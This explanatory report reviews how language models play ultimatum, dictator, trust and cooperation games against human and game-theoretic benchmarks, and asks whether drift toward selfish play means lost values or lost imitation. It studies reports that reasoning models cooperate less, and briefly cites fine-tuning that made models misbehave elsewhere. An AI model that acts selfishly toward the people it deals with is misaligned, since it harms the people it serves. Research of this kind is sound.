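# Language models and homo economicus in the ultimatum, dictator and trust games

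## The three games and how people play them

The ultimatum, dictator and trust games are short experiments in which two strangers divide a sum of money. People who play them share with strangers, repay trust and give up money to punish unfairness. Some studies find that language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) do less of this when they are newer or when they reason before choosing. The question is whether models are moving toward *homo economicus*, the agent who chooses consistently and strategically and cares only about its own payoff, and whether such a shift would mean that they have lost cooperative values or only that they have stopped copying people.

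The baseline for drift in this report is the own-payoff benchmark, the choice that maximises a player's own money when all players do the same and know this of one another. Game theorists find it by backward induction, working out the last decision first, then the one before it, and so on. The result is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a plan for each player that remains that player's best choice from every point in the game onward, including points that play never reaches.

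### The rules and the own-payoff benchmark

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder part of a sum of money, called the pie, and the responder accepts or rejects the offer. If the pie is $10 and the responder accepts an offer of $4, the proposer gets $6 and the responder gets $4. If the responder rejects the offer, neither gets anything.

Backward induction starts with the responder, who moves last. A responder who cares only about money accepts any positive offer, because even $1 is better than nothing. The proposer can work this out and, if offers come in whole dollars, offers $1 and keeps $9. (An offer of zero leaves the responder indifferent, so there is a second equilibrium in which the proposer offers nothing and the responder accepts.) The responder could announce beforehand that she will reject anything under $4, and a proposer who believed her would do best to offer $4.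 But once the proposer has offered $1, carrying out the threat would cost the responder a dollar, so backward induction rules it out.

All this assumes two selfish players who each know that the other is selfish. A selfish proposer who faces ordinary people may earn more by offering more. Suppose people always accept $4 but accept $1 only half the time. Offering $4 then earns the proposer $6, while offering $1 earns $4.50 on average. Even a selfish proposer would offer $4 in this case, so a generous offer doesn't prove that the proposer is generous.

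The dictator game removes the responder's veto. The dictator has $10 and decides how much to give a recipient, so a dictator who gives $3 keeps $7. This is the only decision in the game, so there is no need to reason backward, and the benchmark is to keep the whole $10. Because the recipient can't reject the split, fear of rejection can't explain a gift, which makes the game a useful check on the ultimatum game.

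The trust game has two moves again. In the original version, which Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe published in 1995, a sender and a receiver each start with $10. The sender passes on some amount *x*, the experimenter triples it, and the receiver then sends back any amount *y* out of the 3*x* that arrived. Their final holdings are:

- sender: 10 − *x* + *y*
- receiver: 10 + 3*x* − *y*

If the sender passes on $5, the receiver gets $15. If the receiver then returns $6, the sender ends with $11 and the receiver with $19, so both gain. But the receiver moves last, and every dollar returned reduces the receiver's total, so a receiver who cares only about money returns nothing. A sender who foresees this expects to end up with 10 − *x* and therefore sends nothing. Both finish with the $10 they started with. If the sender had passed on everything and the receiver had returned $20, each would have finished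 with $20.

Several studies of language models also use two games about cooperation, one of which is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In the usual version, each earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns 0. Defecting earns a player more whatever the other does, so the benchmark is for both to defect, although each would earn more if both cooperated.

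In the public goods game, each member of a group decides how much of an endowment to put into a common pool, which the experimenter multiplies and shares out equally. If four players each receive 0.4 points for every point in the pool, a contributor loses 0.6 points for each point contributed while the group as a whole receives 1.6, so the homo economicus benchmark is to contribute nothing.

Researchers run each of these games either once with a given partner (one-shot) or several times with the same partner (repeated). Repetition gives even a selfish player a reason to be kind, because the partner may return the kindness later. That reason disappears when both players know which round is the last. In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, two selfish players both defect in round ten because no rounds follow it. Both know this in round nine, and nothing they do then can change it, so they defect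 in round nine too, and so on back to the first round. The benchmark for this game is therefore defection in all ten rounds.

### How people play

Economists have combined the results of these experiments in meta-analyses. *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen, 2004) combined 75 results from 37 papers. *Dictator games* (Engel, 2011) combined results from the dictator game, and *Trust games* (Johnson and Mislin, 2011) covered 162 replications of the trust game with more than 23,000 participants. For the trust game, the table below gives the human averages used as benchmarks in two recent studies of language models, *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) and *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026). The figures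 for the two cooperation games come from Affonso's summary of the human literature.

| Decision | Own-payoff benchmark | Average among people | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum game: offer | smallest possible amount | 40% of the pie | Oosterbeek and colleagues |
| Ultimatum game: rejections | no positive offer | 16% of offers | Oosterbeek and colleagues |
| Dictator game: gift | nothing | 28% of the endowment | Engel |
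| Trust game: amount sent | nothing | about 50% of the endowment | Bin Tareaf; Affonso |
| Trust game: amount returned | nothing | about 37% of the tripled amount | Bin Tareaf; Affonso |
| One-shot prisoner's dilemma: cooperation | never | about 37% of choices | Affonso |
| Public goods game: contribution | nothing | about 38% of the endowment | Affonso |

People depart from the benchmark in every row, but some of the averages obscure large differences between them. About 64% of dictators give something, so more than a third give nothing, exactly as homo economicus would. If the average gift across all dictators is 28%, those who give something must give more than 40% on average, so few people give close to the overall mean.

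The average offer is 40% in the ultimatum game and 28% in the dictator game, which fits the idea that proposers offer money partly to avoid rejection and partly because they value fairness. The difference is only a rough guide to how much each motive contributes, since the two averages come from different sets of experiments.

Senders in the trust game make only a small profit on average. A sender who starts with $10 and passes on $5, which is tripled to $15, gets back 37% of that, or $5.55, and ends with $10.55. Senders break even when receivers return a third of what they get, and on average receivers return only slightly more than that.

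The 16% rejection rate covers only the offers that proposers actually made. Most of those were not insulting, so we can't tell from it how often people would reject 10% of the pie. To learn more, some experimenters use the strategy method, in which responders name the smallest share they would accept, called the minimum acceptable offer, before any offer arrives. The method itself affects rejection rates, which Oosterbeek and colleagues found were about 13 percentage points higher in studies that used it than in studies where responders faced an actual offer.

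Averages also differ between studies. In the ultimatum game, mean offers ranged from 26% to 58% and rejection rates from zero to 40%. The 26% comes from Henrich's experiment in the Peruvian Amazon, where 21 people each had $160 to divide. Toward the high end, Buchan and colleagues found an average of 51% among 11 participants in Japan who were dividing $50. Both groups are too small to support conclusions about national character. Of two studies that compared the United States with Japan, one found higher offers in the US and the other found higher offers in Japan.

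Oosterbeek and colleagues grouped the results by region and found no significant differences in what proposers offered, but responders' rejection rates did differ. Compared with responders in the eastern United States, those in Asia rejected offers more often, by about 13 percentage points, though that estimate is imprecise, and those in the western United States rejected them less often, by about 7. The researchers also tested whether behaviour was related to measured cultural traits, including individualism and general trust. They found a link only for respect for authority, with proposers offering less where it was higher.

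Larger sums change offers surprisingly little. The offered share fell by less than six percentage points between the smallest pie in the data and the largest, which was worth more than a sixth of annual income per head. Responders reject offers less often when more money is at stake. Participants' field of study made no detectable difference, although economics students might be expected to have learned the benchmark in class.

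The spread is at least as wide in the trust game. *Cultures of Kindness*, an earlier version of Johnson and Mislin's analysis with 84 replications, cites one study in which senders passed on 31% of their money and another in which they passed on 76%. Differences in experimental procedure accounted for about 40% of the variation in the amount sent and about 30% of the variation in the share returned. Their larger 2011 analysis found that people send less in Africa than in North America, and that the amount sent also depends on whether the partner is real or simulated.

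In 2014, Zhang and Ortmann re-analysed the data behind Engel's study of the dictator game. They confirmed most of its findings, but found that people give less when the rules also let them take money from the recipient. So there is no single human result for a model to match. Human results vary widely around a central tendency, partly because experimenters set up the games differently.

Behaviour also changes over the course of repeated games. Contributions to a public good start near half the endowment and fall from round to round. Affonso reports that in a prisoner's dilemma with a known end, 10 to 20% of people typically still cooperate in the last round, compared with a benchmark of zero.

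### How a language model plays

A language model takes in text and continues it, so a researcher has it play a game by describing the game in a text called a prompt. The researcher states the rules and payoffs, gives the model a role and asks for a choice. Affonso's prompt for the prisoner's dilemma is typical. Affonso tells the model that it is playing with another player for ten rounds, lists the points for each combination of choices, gives both players' earlier moves and asks for this round's move. Affonso labels the options with arbitrary letters instead of "cooperate" and "defect", and shuffles the labels between trials so that a bias toward one letter isn't mistaken for a tendency to cooperate. A program reads the answer, calculates the points and writes the next prompt.

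Models usually choose each word by a weighted random draw, so the same prompt can produce different answers. The temperature setting controls how random the draw is. Researchers therefore ask many times. Bin Tareaf ran six batches of 50 one-shot games for most models at a temperature of 0.7. In *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation*, Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona (2026) asked each of eight language models for 50 answers per game.

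However, fifty answers from one model are not distributed like answers from fifty people. Saxena and colleagues found that language models often give the most common human answer but miss the spread around it. A model that offers half the money every time, for example, may match the most common human offer but not the range of offers people make. The researchers also tested decision models, a newer type of AI model that assigns a probability to each of a fixed list of options and writes no text. In 79 of 80 pairwise comparisons on the economic games, the best decision models came significantly closer to the human distribution than the language models did.

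Language models play these games without real money. A model's "own payoff" is a number that the prompt assigns to the player whose role the model takes. This makes the comparison with people slightly uneven, because the human averages for the ultimatum game come from Oosterbeek and colleagues, who deliberately excluded studies in which people played for imaginary money.

Another problem arises when the same model plays both roles. If it always offers half as proposer, it never receives a low offer as responder, so a rejection rate of zero does not show whether it would reject one. Bin Tareaf dealt with this by giving responders nine fixed offers, ranging from 10 to 50 points out of 100, with twenty games at each.

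Wording can also matter. Bin Tareaf changed how the games were presented while keeping the information the same, for example by turning a table into prose, and detected a change in behaviour in only 8 of 71 comparisons. But in one of those 8, swapping the order of two options cut one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points. Changes to the content, such as describing the player as self-interested or asking the model to think step by step, changed behaviour in 56 of 111 comparisons. A single prompt is weak evidence about a model's general disposition, even if the researcher repeats it many times.

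### Post-training and reasoning models

In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, developers adjust the model's weights, which are its internal numbers, until it predicts the next word well across an enormous body of text. That text includes examples of people haggling and giving gifts, as well as textbooks and papers about these games. The resulting model can continue almost any document but has no settled way of behaving toward a user.

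Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining and shapes how the model behaves. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers, and the model is trained to produce more of the sort they prefer. In another, a model grades answers against a list of written principles, and the grades are used in training. A third rewards correct answers, typically in mathematics or programming, where a program can check the result. Developers mix these methods in different proportions and rarely publish the full details. Any of these methods could change how a model plays the ultimatum game, though presumably few developers have the game in mind. Raters might favour answers that sound considerate, while practice on problems with one right answer might make a model more inclined to work out a game's solution than to play the part of someone in it.

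A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. The training usually rewards correct answers. The model attempts a problem many times, and chains of steps that end in the right result become more likely. In a game, such a model may write out the backward induction given above before it names an offer, but it doesn't have to follow the result.

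This differs from asking an ordinary model to think step by step, which changes the prompt but not the weights. Some models also have a switch that turns the long chain on or off, or a setting for its length. Bin Tareaf kept the switch off in the models that had one and included a single reasoning-trained model for contrast, while Saxena and colleagues varied the reasoning setting in two of their eight models. Turning reasoning on and off in one model comes close to isolating its effect on the model's choices, whereas comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one also brings in every other difference in their training.

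## Self-interest, consistency and strategic skill in homo economicus

Homo economicus has three properties: it cares only about its own payoff, chooses consistently, and predicts well what other players will do. A player can have one of these without the others, though they are easy to confuse because the textbook agent has all three. A dictator who always splits the money equally is consistent but not selfish. A proposer who offers a stranger $1 out of $10, expecting the stranger to accept, may be entirely selfish but predict wrongly and earn nothing when the offer is rejected.

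If a newer language model offers less than an older one, any claim about drift depends on the reason. The newer model may put less weight on the other player's payoff, predict that the other player will accept less, or be reacting to some detail of the prompt.

### Consistency without selfishness

Economists have often treated rational choice and self-interest as the same thing. Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, traced the habit to F. Y. Edgeworth, who in 1881 made self-interest the first principle of economics while admitting that most real people were "impure" egoists. Sen found another source in the theory of revealed preference, in which economists infer preferences from choices alone. If you choose *x* when you could have had *y*, the theorist concludes that you prefer *x* and gives it a higher number, called its utility. As long as your choices are consistent, you maximise your own utility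 in this sense whether you are "a single-minded egoist or a raving altruist or a class conscious ...".

Sen called this "definitional egoism". He objected that it makes self-interest true by definition and so explains nothing, since a choice may be a compromise among several considerations, of which one's own welfare is only one. In the games in this report, a player's own payoff is the money or points they receive, so experiments can test whether players care only about that.

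Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, ran such an experiment with 176 economics students, using a dictator game in which the price of giving varied. In one decision, the student divided 40 tokens worth 3 points each if kept and 1 point each if passed on, so giving was expensive. In another, the 40 tokens were worth 1 point each if kept and 3 if passed on, so giving was cheap. Each student made eight or eleven such decisions, and each point was worth ten cents.

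Varying the price of giving can reveal that a player's choices are inconsistent. Suppose each token is worth three points to a player if she keeps it and one point to the other player if she passes it on. She keeps 5 tokens and passes on 35, so she gets 15 points and the other player gets 35. When the values are reversed, she keeps 35 tokens and passes on 5, so she gets 35 points and the other player gets 15. In each case she had enough tokens to produce the outcome she chose in the other case, with some left over. Her first choice implies that she prefers 15–35 to 35–15, and her second implies the reverse. No stable preference, selfish or generous, could produce both choices.

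The generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, rules out contradictions like this one. If a player's choices rank outcome A at least as high as outcome B, directly or through a chain of other choices, the player must never choose B when A would have cost less than the whole budget. Choices satisfy GARP if and only if some well-behaved utility function could have generated them. Economists measure the size of violations with the critical cost efficiency index. A score of 1 means no violations, or only ones that a vanishingly small cut to the budgets would remove. A score of 0.95 means the contradictions disappear once every budget shrinks by 5%.

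Eighteen of the 176 students violated one of the axioms that Andreoni and Miller tested, but only three scored below 0.95. So more than 98% were consistent for practical purposes, and most of them weren't selfish. Only 40 students, or 23%, always kept everything. Another 25 always equalised the two payoffs. In the decisions above, that means keeping 10 tokens when a kept token is worth more points than a given one, and 30 when it is worth fewer. Either way, each player gets 30 points. Eleven students gave all the tokens to whichever player would get more points for them. The rest fell between these types. *Individual Preferences for Giving* (Fisman, Kariv and Markovits, 2005) also found that preferences varied widely between people, from perfectly selfish to strongly egalitarian.

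To check that their test could detect inconsistent choices, Andreoni and Miller also simulated players who chose at random. When these players made eight decisions, 78% of them violated the axioms, and when they made eleven, 95% did.

In the last session, the researchers added decisions in which students could lower the value of everyone's points, including their own. About 23% were willing to give up money to reduce the other player's payoff. So people who care about more than their own payoff are not always kind. A responder who rejects a low offer in the ultimatum game also gives up money to make the proposer worse off.

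### GPT-3.5 as a consistent and generous player

*The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) applied the GARP test to GPT-3.5-Turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT and now several generations old. In each run, the model made 25 decisions, dividing 100 points between two goods at varying prices. In three versions of the test, the goods were risky assets, payments now or a month later, and foods. In the version about sharing, they were a payment to the model and a payment to another, randomly matched participant.

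GPT-3.5's sharing choices violated GARP in only 19 of 100 runs. Its average consistency score was 0.997, compared with 0.967 for people given the same task. Chen and colleagues also estimated how much weight each player put on its own payment, on a scale where 1 is pure selfishness and 0.5 treats both players alike. The estimate was 0.735 for people and 0.512 for GPT-3.5. The model was therefore closer than people to homo economicus in consistency, which is all that the term "economic rationality" covers, but further away in selfishness.

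The model's choices were less consistent when the task was presented differently. The original prompts stated prices in the form "1 point = X units", and when the researchers restated the same prices as "Y points = 1 unit", the score for sharing fell to 0.698. The model tended to allocate more to whichever player's payment had become more expensive. Offering a list of eleven options instead of a free choice lowered the score to 0.871. People's scores also dropped when the format changed, but by less. Chen and colleagues suggest that equal splits are common in text about dividing money and that the model defaulted to them when the task was unfamiliar, though they didn't test this.

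Later work gives little reason to treat consistency as a fixed trait of a model. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) points out that Chen and colleagues used only two goods and a few budgets, and cites a 2025 experiment by Wen in which giving a model a role such as "economist" made its choices much less consistent. In portfolio choices, *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that models handled economic content much like textbook rational agents but could still be affected by features with no economic relevance. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that the results of such tests depend on the prompt, the model, its version and the subject of the choice.

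### Putting numbers on fairness

GARP shows whether some preference could explain a player's choices, but not which one. For that, researchers need a formula. In 1999 the economists Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, proposed one for inequity aversion, the dislike of unequal payoffs. For two players, *i* and *j*, with payoffs *x*ᵢ and *x*ⱼ, player *i*'s utility is:

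*U*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ − α · max(*x*ⱼ − *x*ᵢ, 0) − β · max(*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ, 0)

The parameter α is the weight a player puts on being behind, and β is the weight on being ahead. Only one penalty can apply at a time. If α and β are both zero, the player cares only about money.

Fehr and Schmidt assume that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead, so β is never larger than α. They also keep β between 0 and 1, since a player with a β of 1 would throw away a dollar to reduce her lead. They set no upper limit on α. A player with an α of 4 would pay a dollar to cut a richer player's payoff by $1.25. Fehr and Schmidt change what players want but still assume they are as rational as homo economicus.

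The formula gives the smallest offer that a responder will accept. Let the pie be 1 and the offer be *s*, with *s* below one half. If the responder accepts, she gets *s*, the proposer gets 1 − *s*, and she is behind by 1 − 2*s*. Her utility is *s* − α(1 − 2*s*). If she rejects, both players get nothing and her utility is zero. She therefore accepts when:

*s* − α(1 − 2*s*) ≥ 0, which rearranges to *s* ≥ α / (1 + 2α)

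With an α of 0.5, the threshold is 0.5/2, or 25% of the pie. With an α of 1, it is one third. As α grows, the threshold approaches one half but never reaches it, so every responder accepts an equal split.

A dictator who gives away *s*, up to half the pie, has utility (1 − *s*) − β(1 − 2*s*). Each dollar given moves from the dictator to the other player, so it narrows the gap between them by two dollars, which is worth 2β to the dictator. If β is below 0.5, this is less than the dollar given up, so the dictator keeps everything. If β is above 0.5, the dictator gives half. At exactly 0.5, the dictator is indifferent between all gifts from nothing to half.

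This all-or-half prediction is the formula's most obvious weakness, since many real dictators give 20% or 30%. Fehr and Schmidt acknowledge the problem and suggest that some people's dislike of being ahead doesn't grow in proportion to their lead. They also left intentions out of the formula to keep it simple, so it captures reciprocity only indirectly.

In *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025) estimated Fehr and Schmidt's α and β for Gemma-7B, a small Google model, using ultimatum games with pots of 2 to 10 and whole-number offers. They put α at about 0.454 and β at about 0.542, and give typical human values as 0.6 to 1.0 for α and 0.2 to 0.3 for β. These estimates imply a stronger aversion to being ahead than to being behind, the reverse of what Fehr and Schmidt assume about people.

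I would not lean on either number.

 

Corazzini and colleagues report that Gemma accepted almost any positive offer, but a responder with an α of 0.454 would refuse anything under about 24% of the pot, including 1 or 2 out of 10. A responder who accepts 1 out of 10 must have an α of 0.125 or less. Small pots with whole-number offers can't show whether α is that low, because in a pot of 3 the lowest positive offer is already a third of the money. The estimate of β is also doubtful, because it comes from the average ultimatum offer, and a proposer who doesn't mind being ahead may still offer a lot for fear of rejection.

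### What a selfish proposer should offer

In Fehr and Schmidt's model, a selfish proposer who knows the responder's α offers the smallest share the responder will accept, which is 25% of the pie when α is 0.5. Usually the proposer doesn't know α and has to weigh keeping a larger share against a higher risk of getting nothing. The acceptance rates in this example are invented, but they rise with the offer, as they do among people.

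| Offer out of 100 | Chance of acceptance | Proposer keeps if accepted | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 90 | 18 |
| 20 | 50% | 80 | 40 |
| 30 | 75% | 70 | 52.5 |
| 40 | 95% | 60 | 57 |
| 50 | 100% | 50 | 50 |

The best offer for a purely selfish proposer is 40, which is also the average human offer. A proposer who offers 10 earns less than a third as much. That proposer is worse at predicting how people respond, not more rational or more selfish. If the responder is known to accept anything, even 10 is more than a selfish proposer needs to offer.

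So we can infer little from an ultimatum offer unless we know whom the proposer expects to face. In this example, even an equal split lowers the proposer's payoff by only 7 points on average, which is a small sacrifice.

### The gap between ultimatum and dictator offers

The dictator game has no veto, so comparing it with the ultimatum game helps to separate fairness from fear of rejection. A selfish player gives nothing as a dictator but, with the acceptance rates above, offers 40 in the ultimatum game. The gap of 40 measures how much of the offer is strategic, meaning made to avoid rejection. A player with a β above 0.5 gives 50 in both games and has no gap.

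A small gap is harder to interpret. It may come from a fair player, a selfish player who expects responders to accept anything, or a player who has overlooked the veto. The size of the dictator gift helps distinguish the first two.

*Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) made this comparison with ten language models. The stake ranged from 20 to 200,000 rupees, and each model gave about 300 answers for each game and stake. The figures below are simple averages over the four stakes up to 20,000 rupees, as percentages of the stake.

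| Model | Dictator gift | Ultimatum offer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 4 | 20 | +16 |
| GPT-5.1 | 31 | 45 | +14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24 | 38 | +14 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15 | 29 | +14 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 | 4 | +4 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 39 | 37 | −2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 8 | 2 | −6 |
| GPT-4o | 46 | 34 | −12 |
| GPT-4 | 49 | 23 | −26 |
| Kimi K1.5 | 37 | 6 | −31 |

Only five of the ten models offered more in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game. Polachek and colleagues conclude that the other five failed to grasp the strategic difference between the games. Opus 4.1 came closest to a selfish player who expects that low offers may be rejected. It gave almost nothing in the dictator game and a fifth of the stake in the ultimatum game. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, came closest to the own-payoff benchmark across both games, although Gemini 1.5 Pro offered even less in the ultimatum game.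 Average offers of 2% or 4% would probably earn a proposer very little against human responders.

From GPT-4 to GPT-4o to GPT-5.1, the average dictator gift by OpenAI's models fell from 49% to 46% to 31%, while the ultimatum offer rose from 23% to 34% to 45%. Neither game is enough on its own, because the falling gifts suggest a drift toward homo economicus and the rising offers suggest a drift away from it. Together, the results fit a growing tendency to anticipate rejection, although GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest of the four OpenAI models, already offered 14 points more in the ultimatum game than it gave in the dictator game. The model names are uncertain, because the paper's text has GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 where its list of software identifiers points to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

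The instructions also make a negative gap harder to interpret. Polachek and colleagues took most of their wording from a 2011 experiment in villages in northeast India by Andersen and colleagues, who wrote it to encourage low offers. The human proposers in that experiment offered only 19% on average. In both games, Polachek and colleagues told the models that a proposer who wants as much money as possible should offer the minimum. In the ultimatum game, they added that a responder with the same aim should accept any positive amount. If a model treated this as a description of the actual responder, it had good reason to offer little.

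The researchers also asked the models to answer as if they were human, which encourages higher offers. DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning shows the conflict between the two instructions. In one example with a stake of 20 rupees, it states that people often reject offers below 20% and that the instructions point to an offer of 1, then switches repeatedly between several amounts before settling on 5. When the researchers repeated the request to respond as a human just before the model answered, Kimi K1.5's offers rose by an estimated 30 percentage points and Opus 4.1's by 21. The gap therefore depends partly on which instruction has more influence on a model's answer.

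### Matching measures to properties

The choices of players who move last are the easiest to interpret, because these players don't have to predict what anyone else will do. Dictators, responders and receivers in the one-shot trust game choose directly between outcomes. Proposers and senders have to guess what the other player will do, so their choices depend on their predictions as well as their preferences.

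Dictator games that vary only the stake can't test whether a model's choices are consistent. As a dictator, Sonnet 4.5 gave exactly half of 200 rupees, a fifth of 2,000 and half of 200,000. These choices can't violate the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP), even though they look erratic, because a rupee given cost the model a rupee at every stake, and the outcomes it chose at a larger stake were never affordable at a smaller one. To expose a contradiction, researchers have to vary the price of giving, as Andreoni and Miller did, or change the wording while keeping the payoffs the same.

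| Game and measure | Caring only about one's own payoff | Consistency | Predicting others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator game: size of gift | Direct measure: homo economicus gives nothing | None at a single price | None: the recipient has no move |
| Dictator game at several prices: GARP score | None: selfish and generous players can both score 1 | Direct measure | None |
| Ultimatum game: offer | Mixed with predictions | None from one offer | Mixed with preferences |
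| Ultimatum offer minus dictator gift | Weak: a fair player may have no gap | None | A clear positive gap suggests that the proposer anticipates rejection |
| Ultimatum game: rejections or minimum acceptable offer | Direct measure: rejecting a positive offer costs money | Partial: a responder who rejects 20% should also reject 10% | None |
| Trust game: amount sent | Mixed with predictions | None from one choice | Mixed with preferences |
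| One-shot trust game: amount returned | Direct measure: homo economicus returns nothing | None from one choice | None |
| One-shot prisoner's dilemma or public goods game: cooperation | Cooperation counts against pure self-interest, but a fair player who expects others to defect may defect too | None from one choice | Mixed with preferences |
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma: cooperation before the last round | Weak: a selfish player may cooperate to keep the partner cooperating | None without varied payoffs or wording | Mixed with preferences |
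| Any game: same payoffs, different wording | None | Direct measure | None |

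## Two arguments about what a drift would show

Suppose newer models gave less as dictators and accepted lower offers as responders than older ones did. People could still disagree about what had changed. The models might have come to care less about others, or the older models might never have cared and only repeated what people do in these games.

The argument for a loss of values runs as follows:

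1. Choices in these games express a regard for others that also guides a model's other conduct.
2. More capable models choose closer to their own payoff.
3. They don't do this because they read the task differently.
4. So regard for others weakens as models become more capable.

The argument for a loss of imitation starts from the same change in play:

1. Earlier models played fairly because they reproduced human behaviour found in their training text.
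2. More capable models work out the payoffs instead.
3. Reproduced behaviour is not a value.
4. So the change in play shows nothing about a model's values.

Both arguments take a general drift for granted. If there isn't one, neither has anything to explain.

### Regard for others inside and outside the games

Li and Shirado (2025) found that reasoning models cooperated less than ordinary ones. Their paper, *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, is the fullest defence of the loss-of-values reading, but its claim is narrower than the numbered argument. They think reasoning models lack "social intelligence", the ability to reach good outcomes through dealings with others. They argue that present reasoning techniques can push a model toward immediate individual gain, but not that more capable models must lack social intelligence.

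*CoopEval*, a benchmark of ways to sustain cooperation between AI agents, states the worry more broadly. Its summary for lay readers describes a tendency of smarter models to behave more selfishly as a major safety concern. But the remedies it tests change the rules under which agents interact, and good rules can make even selfish agents cooperate. So one can share the concern without believing that the models ever had any regard for others.

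There is some reason to think that people's play in these games reflects a wider disposition. Li and Shirado cite a 2014 study by Peysakhovich, Nowak and Rand, which found that individuals behave consistently across cooperation games and across punishment games, and that this behaviour correlates with how they treat others in real life. This is unsurprising, since people bring the same upbringing and emotions to the laboratory as to everything else.

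How a model answers a dictator-game prompt might have little to do with how it treats a user, because it could learn the first from text about dictator games and the second from post-training on conversations. However, Affonso cites work by Betley and colleagues in which fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) on a narrow task made models misbehave in unrelated areas. A link between games and other conduct is therefore possible in models, but evidence from humans can't establish it.

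Models don't play for real money, so neither their generosity nor their greed has real consequences. A model that keeps every point in a made-up game might still not take anything from a person who would miss it.

### Knowing the selfish answer and choosing it

"More capable" can mean newer, larger or better at long chains of reasoning, and these may not have the same effect. Whichever is meant, being able to work out the own-payoff benchmark doesn't commit a player to choosing it. A fair-minded player also benefits from seeing where each choice leads. Li and Shirado themselves raise the possibility of the reverse pattern, in which a model takes the immediate gain when it responds quickly and cooperates when it thinks longer about the whole group.

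Greater capability does not seem to move every kind of choice toward textbook rationality either. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) found that larger or more advanced models gave more rational answers to questions about beliefs but more human-like answers to questions about preferences. The most advanced models tested were of the generation of GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and the preferences concerned risk and time, so the result is a counterexample to a general rule but is weak evidence about sharing.

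The claim that models haven't changed how they interpret the task is harder to defend than it looks. A typical prompt doesn't state the purpose of the choice, so the model has to infer it. If the prompt is a game theory exam question, the dictator should keep everything. If the model is meant to play an ordinary participant, the dictator should give about what people give. If someone wants to divide actual money, the answer depends on what the model treats as fair. A newer model that is more inclined to treat the prompt as an exam question will give less, even if its regard for others hasn't changed.

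One of Li and Shirado's trials shows how this might happen. They had GPT-4o, an ordinary model, write out five steps before choosing in a public goods game, and its last step was to consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest. The prompt did not set self-interest as an aim, and even described the preferable strategy as uncertain.

Defenders of the loss-of-values argument can reasonably reply that what a model assumes when nobody has told it what to aim for is part of its character. If a new employee treated every unexplained task as a chance to get as much as possible for himself, we wouldn't be reassured to hear that he had misread the instructions. The seriousness of the problem depends on how far the selfish reading extends. It is worse if the model also applies that reading when dividing work or money between real people, and not only in textbook games, where it is answering what it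 takes to be a textbook question.

### Fairness learned from text

Parts of the imitation argument have more defenders than the whole. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025), a review, suggests that language models would behave like humans if left alone, and that post-training can pull them away from this behaviour. Chen and colleagues suspected that GPT-3.5 had picked up its equal splits from text. Barrie and Törnberg, whose objection Bin Tareaf discusses, argued that when simulated societies of models develop shared conventions, we can't tell whether the models are just reproducing experiments they have read about. These claims all concern where the behaviour came from, not whether it amounted to a value.

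Resemblance to people is not enough to support even the claim about origins, because a model with some other reason to split money equally would also match a common human choice. According to the review, one popular measure of human-likeness is easy to satisfy, since a model can get the best possible score by giving the most common human answer every time.

A bigger difficulty is that the training text also contains the selfish answer. Economics textbooks and lecture notes repeatedly state that a rational responder accepts any positive offer. An older model that offers 40% might be copying the results section of a paper, and a newer one that offers 1% might be copying the theory section. If so, both models are imitating their training text, but different parts of it.

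Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, found that post-training made models better at predicting human decisions in one-shot games but worse in repeated ones. They suggest that post-training may reinforce the textbook answer to one-shot games because these games are so common in training text. They tested predictions of what people would do, so the suggestion may not carry over to how models themselves play. Li and Shirado had a related worry. They didn't tell their models that a public goods game would be repeated, partly because the models might have read that cooperation pays in repeated games.

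Changing the payoffs helps distinguish copying from calculation. In one of Bin Tareaf's variants of the ultimatum game, a responder who rejects gets 40 points out of 100 instead of nothing. A responder who copies the textbook rule of accepting any offer above zero accepts 10 points. One who copies the human habit of refusing less than about a third rejects 10 but accepts 35. A responder who maximises her own payoff rejects both, because each is less than the 40 she gets by rejecting.

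However, this variant doesn't distinguish selfish calculation from calculation that weighs fairness. Suppose a responder has Fehr and Schmidt's inequity aversion, with an α (the dislike of being behind) of 0.5 and a β (the dislike of being ahead) of 0.25, and the proposer still gets nothing after a rejection. Accepting 35 leaves her 30 points behind, so it is worth 35 − 0.5 × 30 = 20 to her. Rejecting leaves her 40 points ahead and is worth 40 − 0.25 × 40 = 30, so she rejects the offer, as a selfish responder would.

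Her example also shows a gap in the imitation argument. A capable model that can "work out the payoffs" could use the same arithmetic to make them equal or to maximise their total. If it maximises its own payoff, that aim must come from something other than the arithmetic, such as the prompt, the textbooks or post-training.

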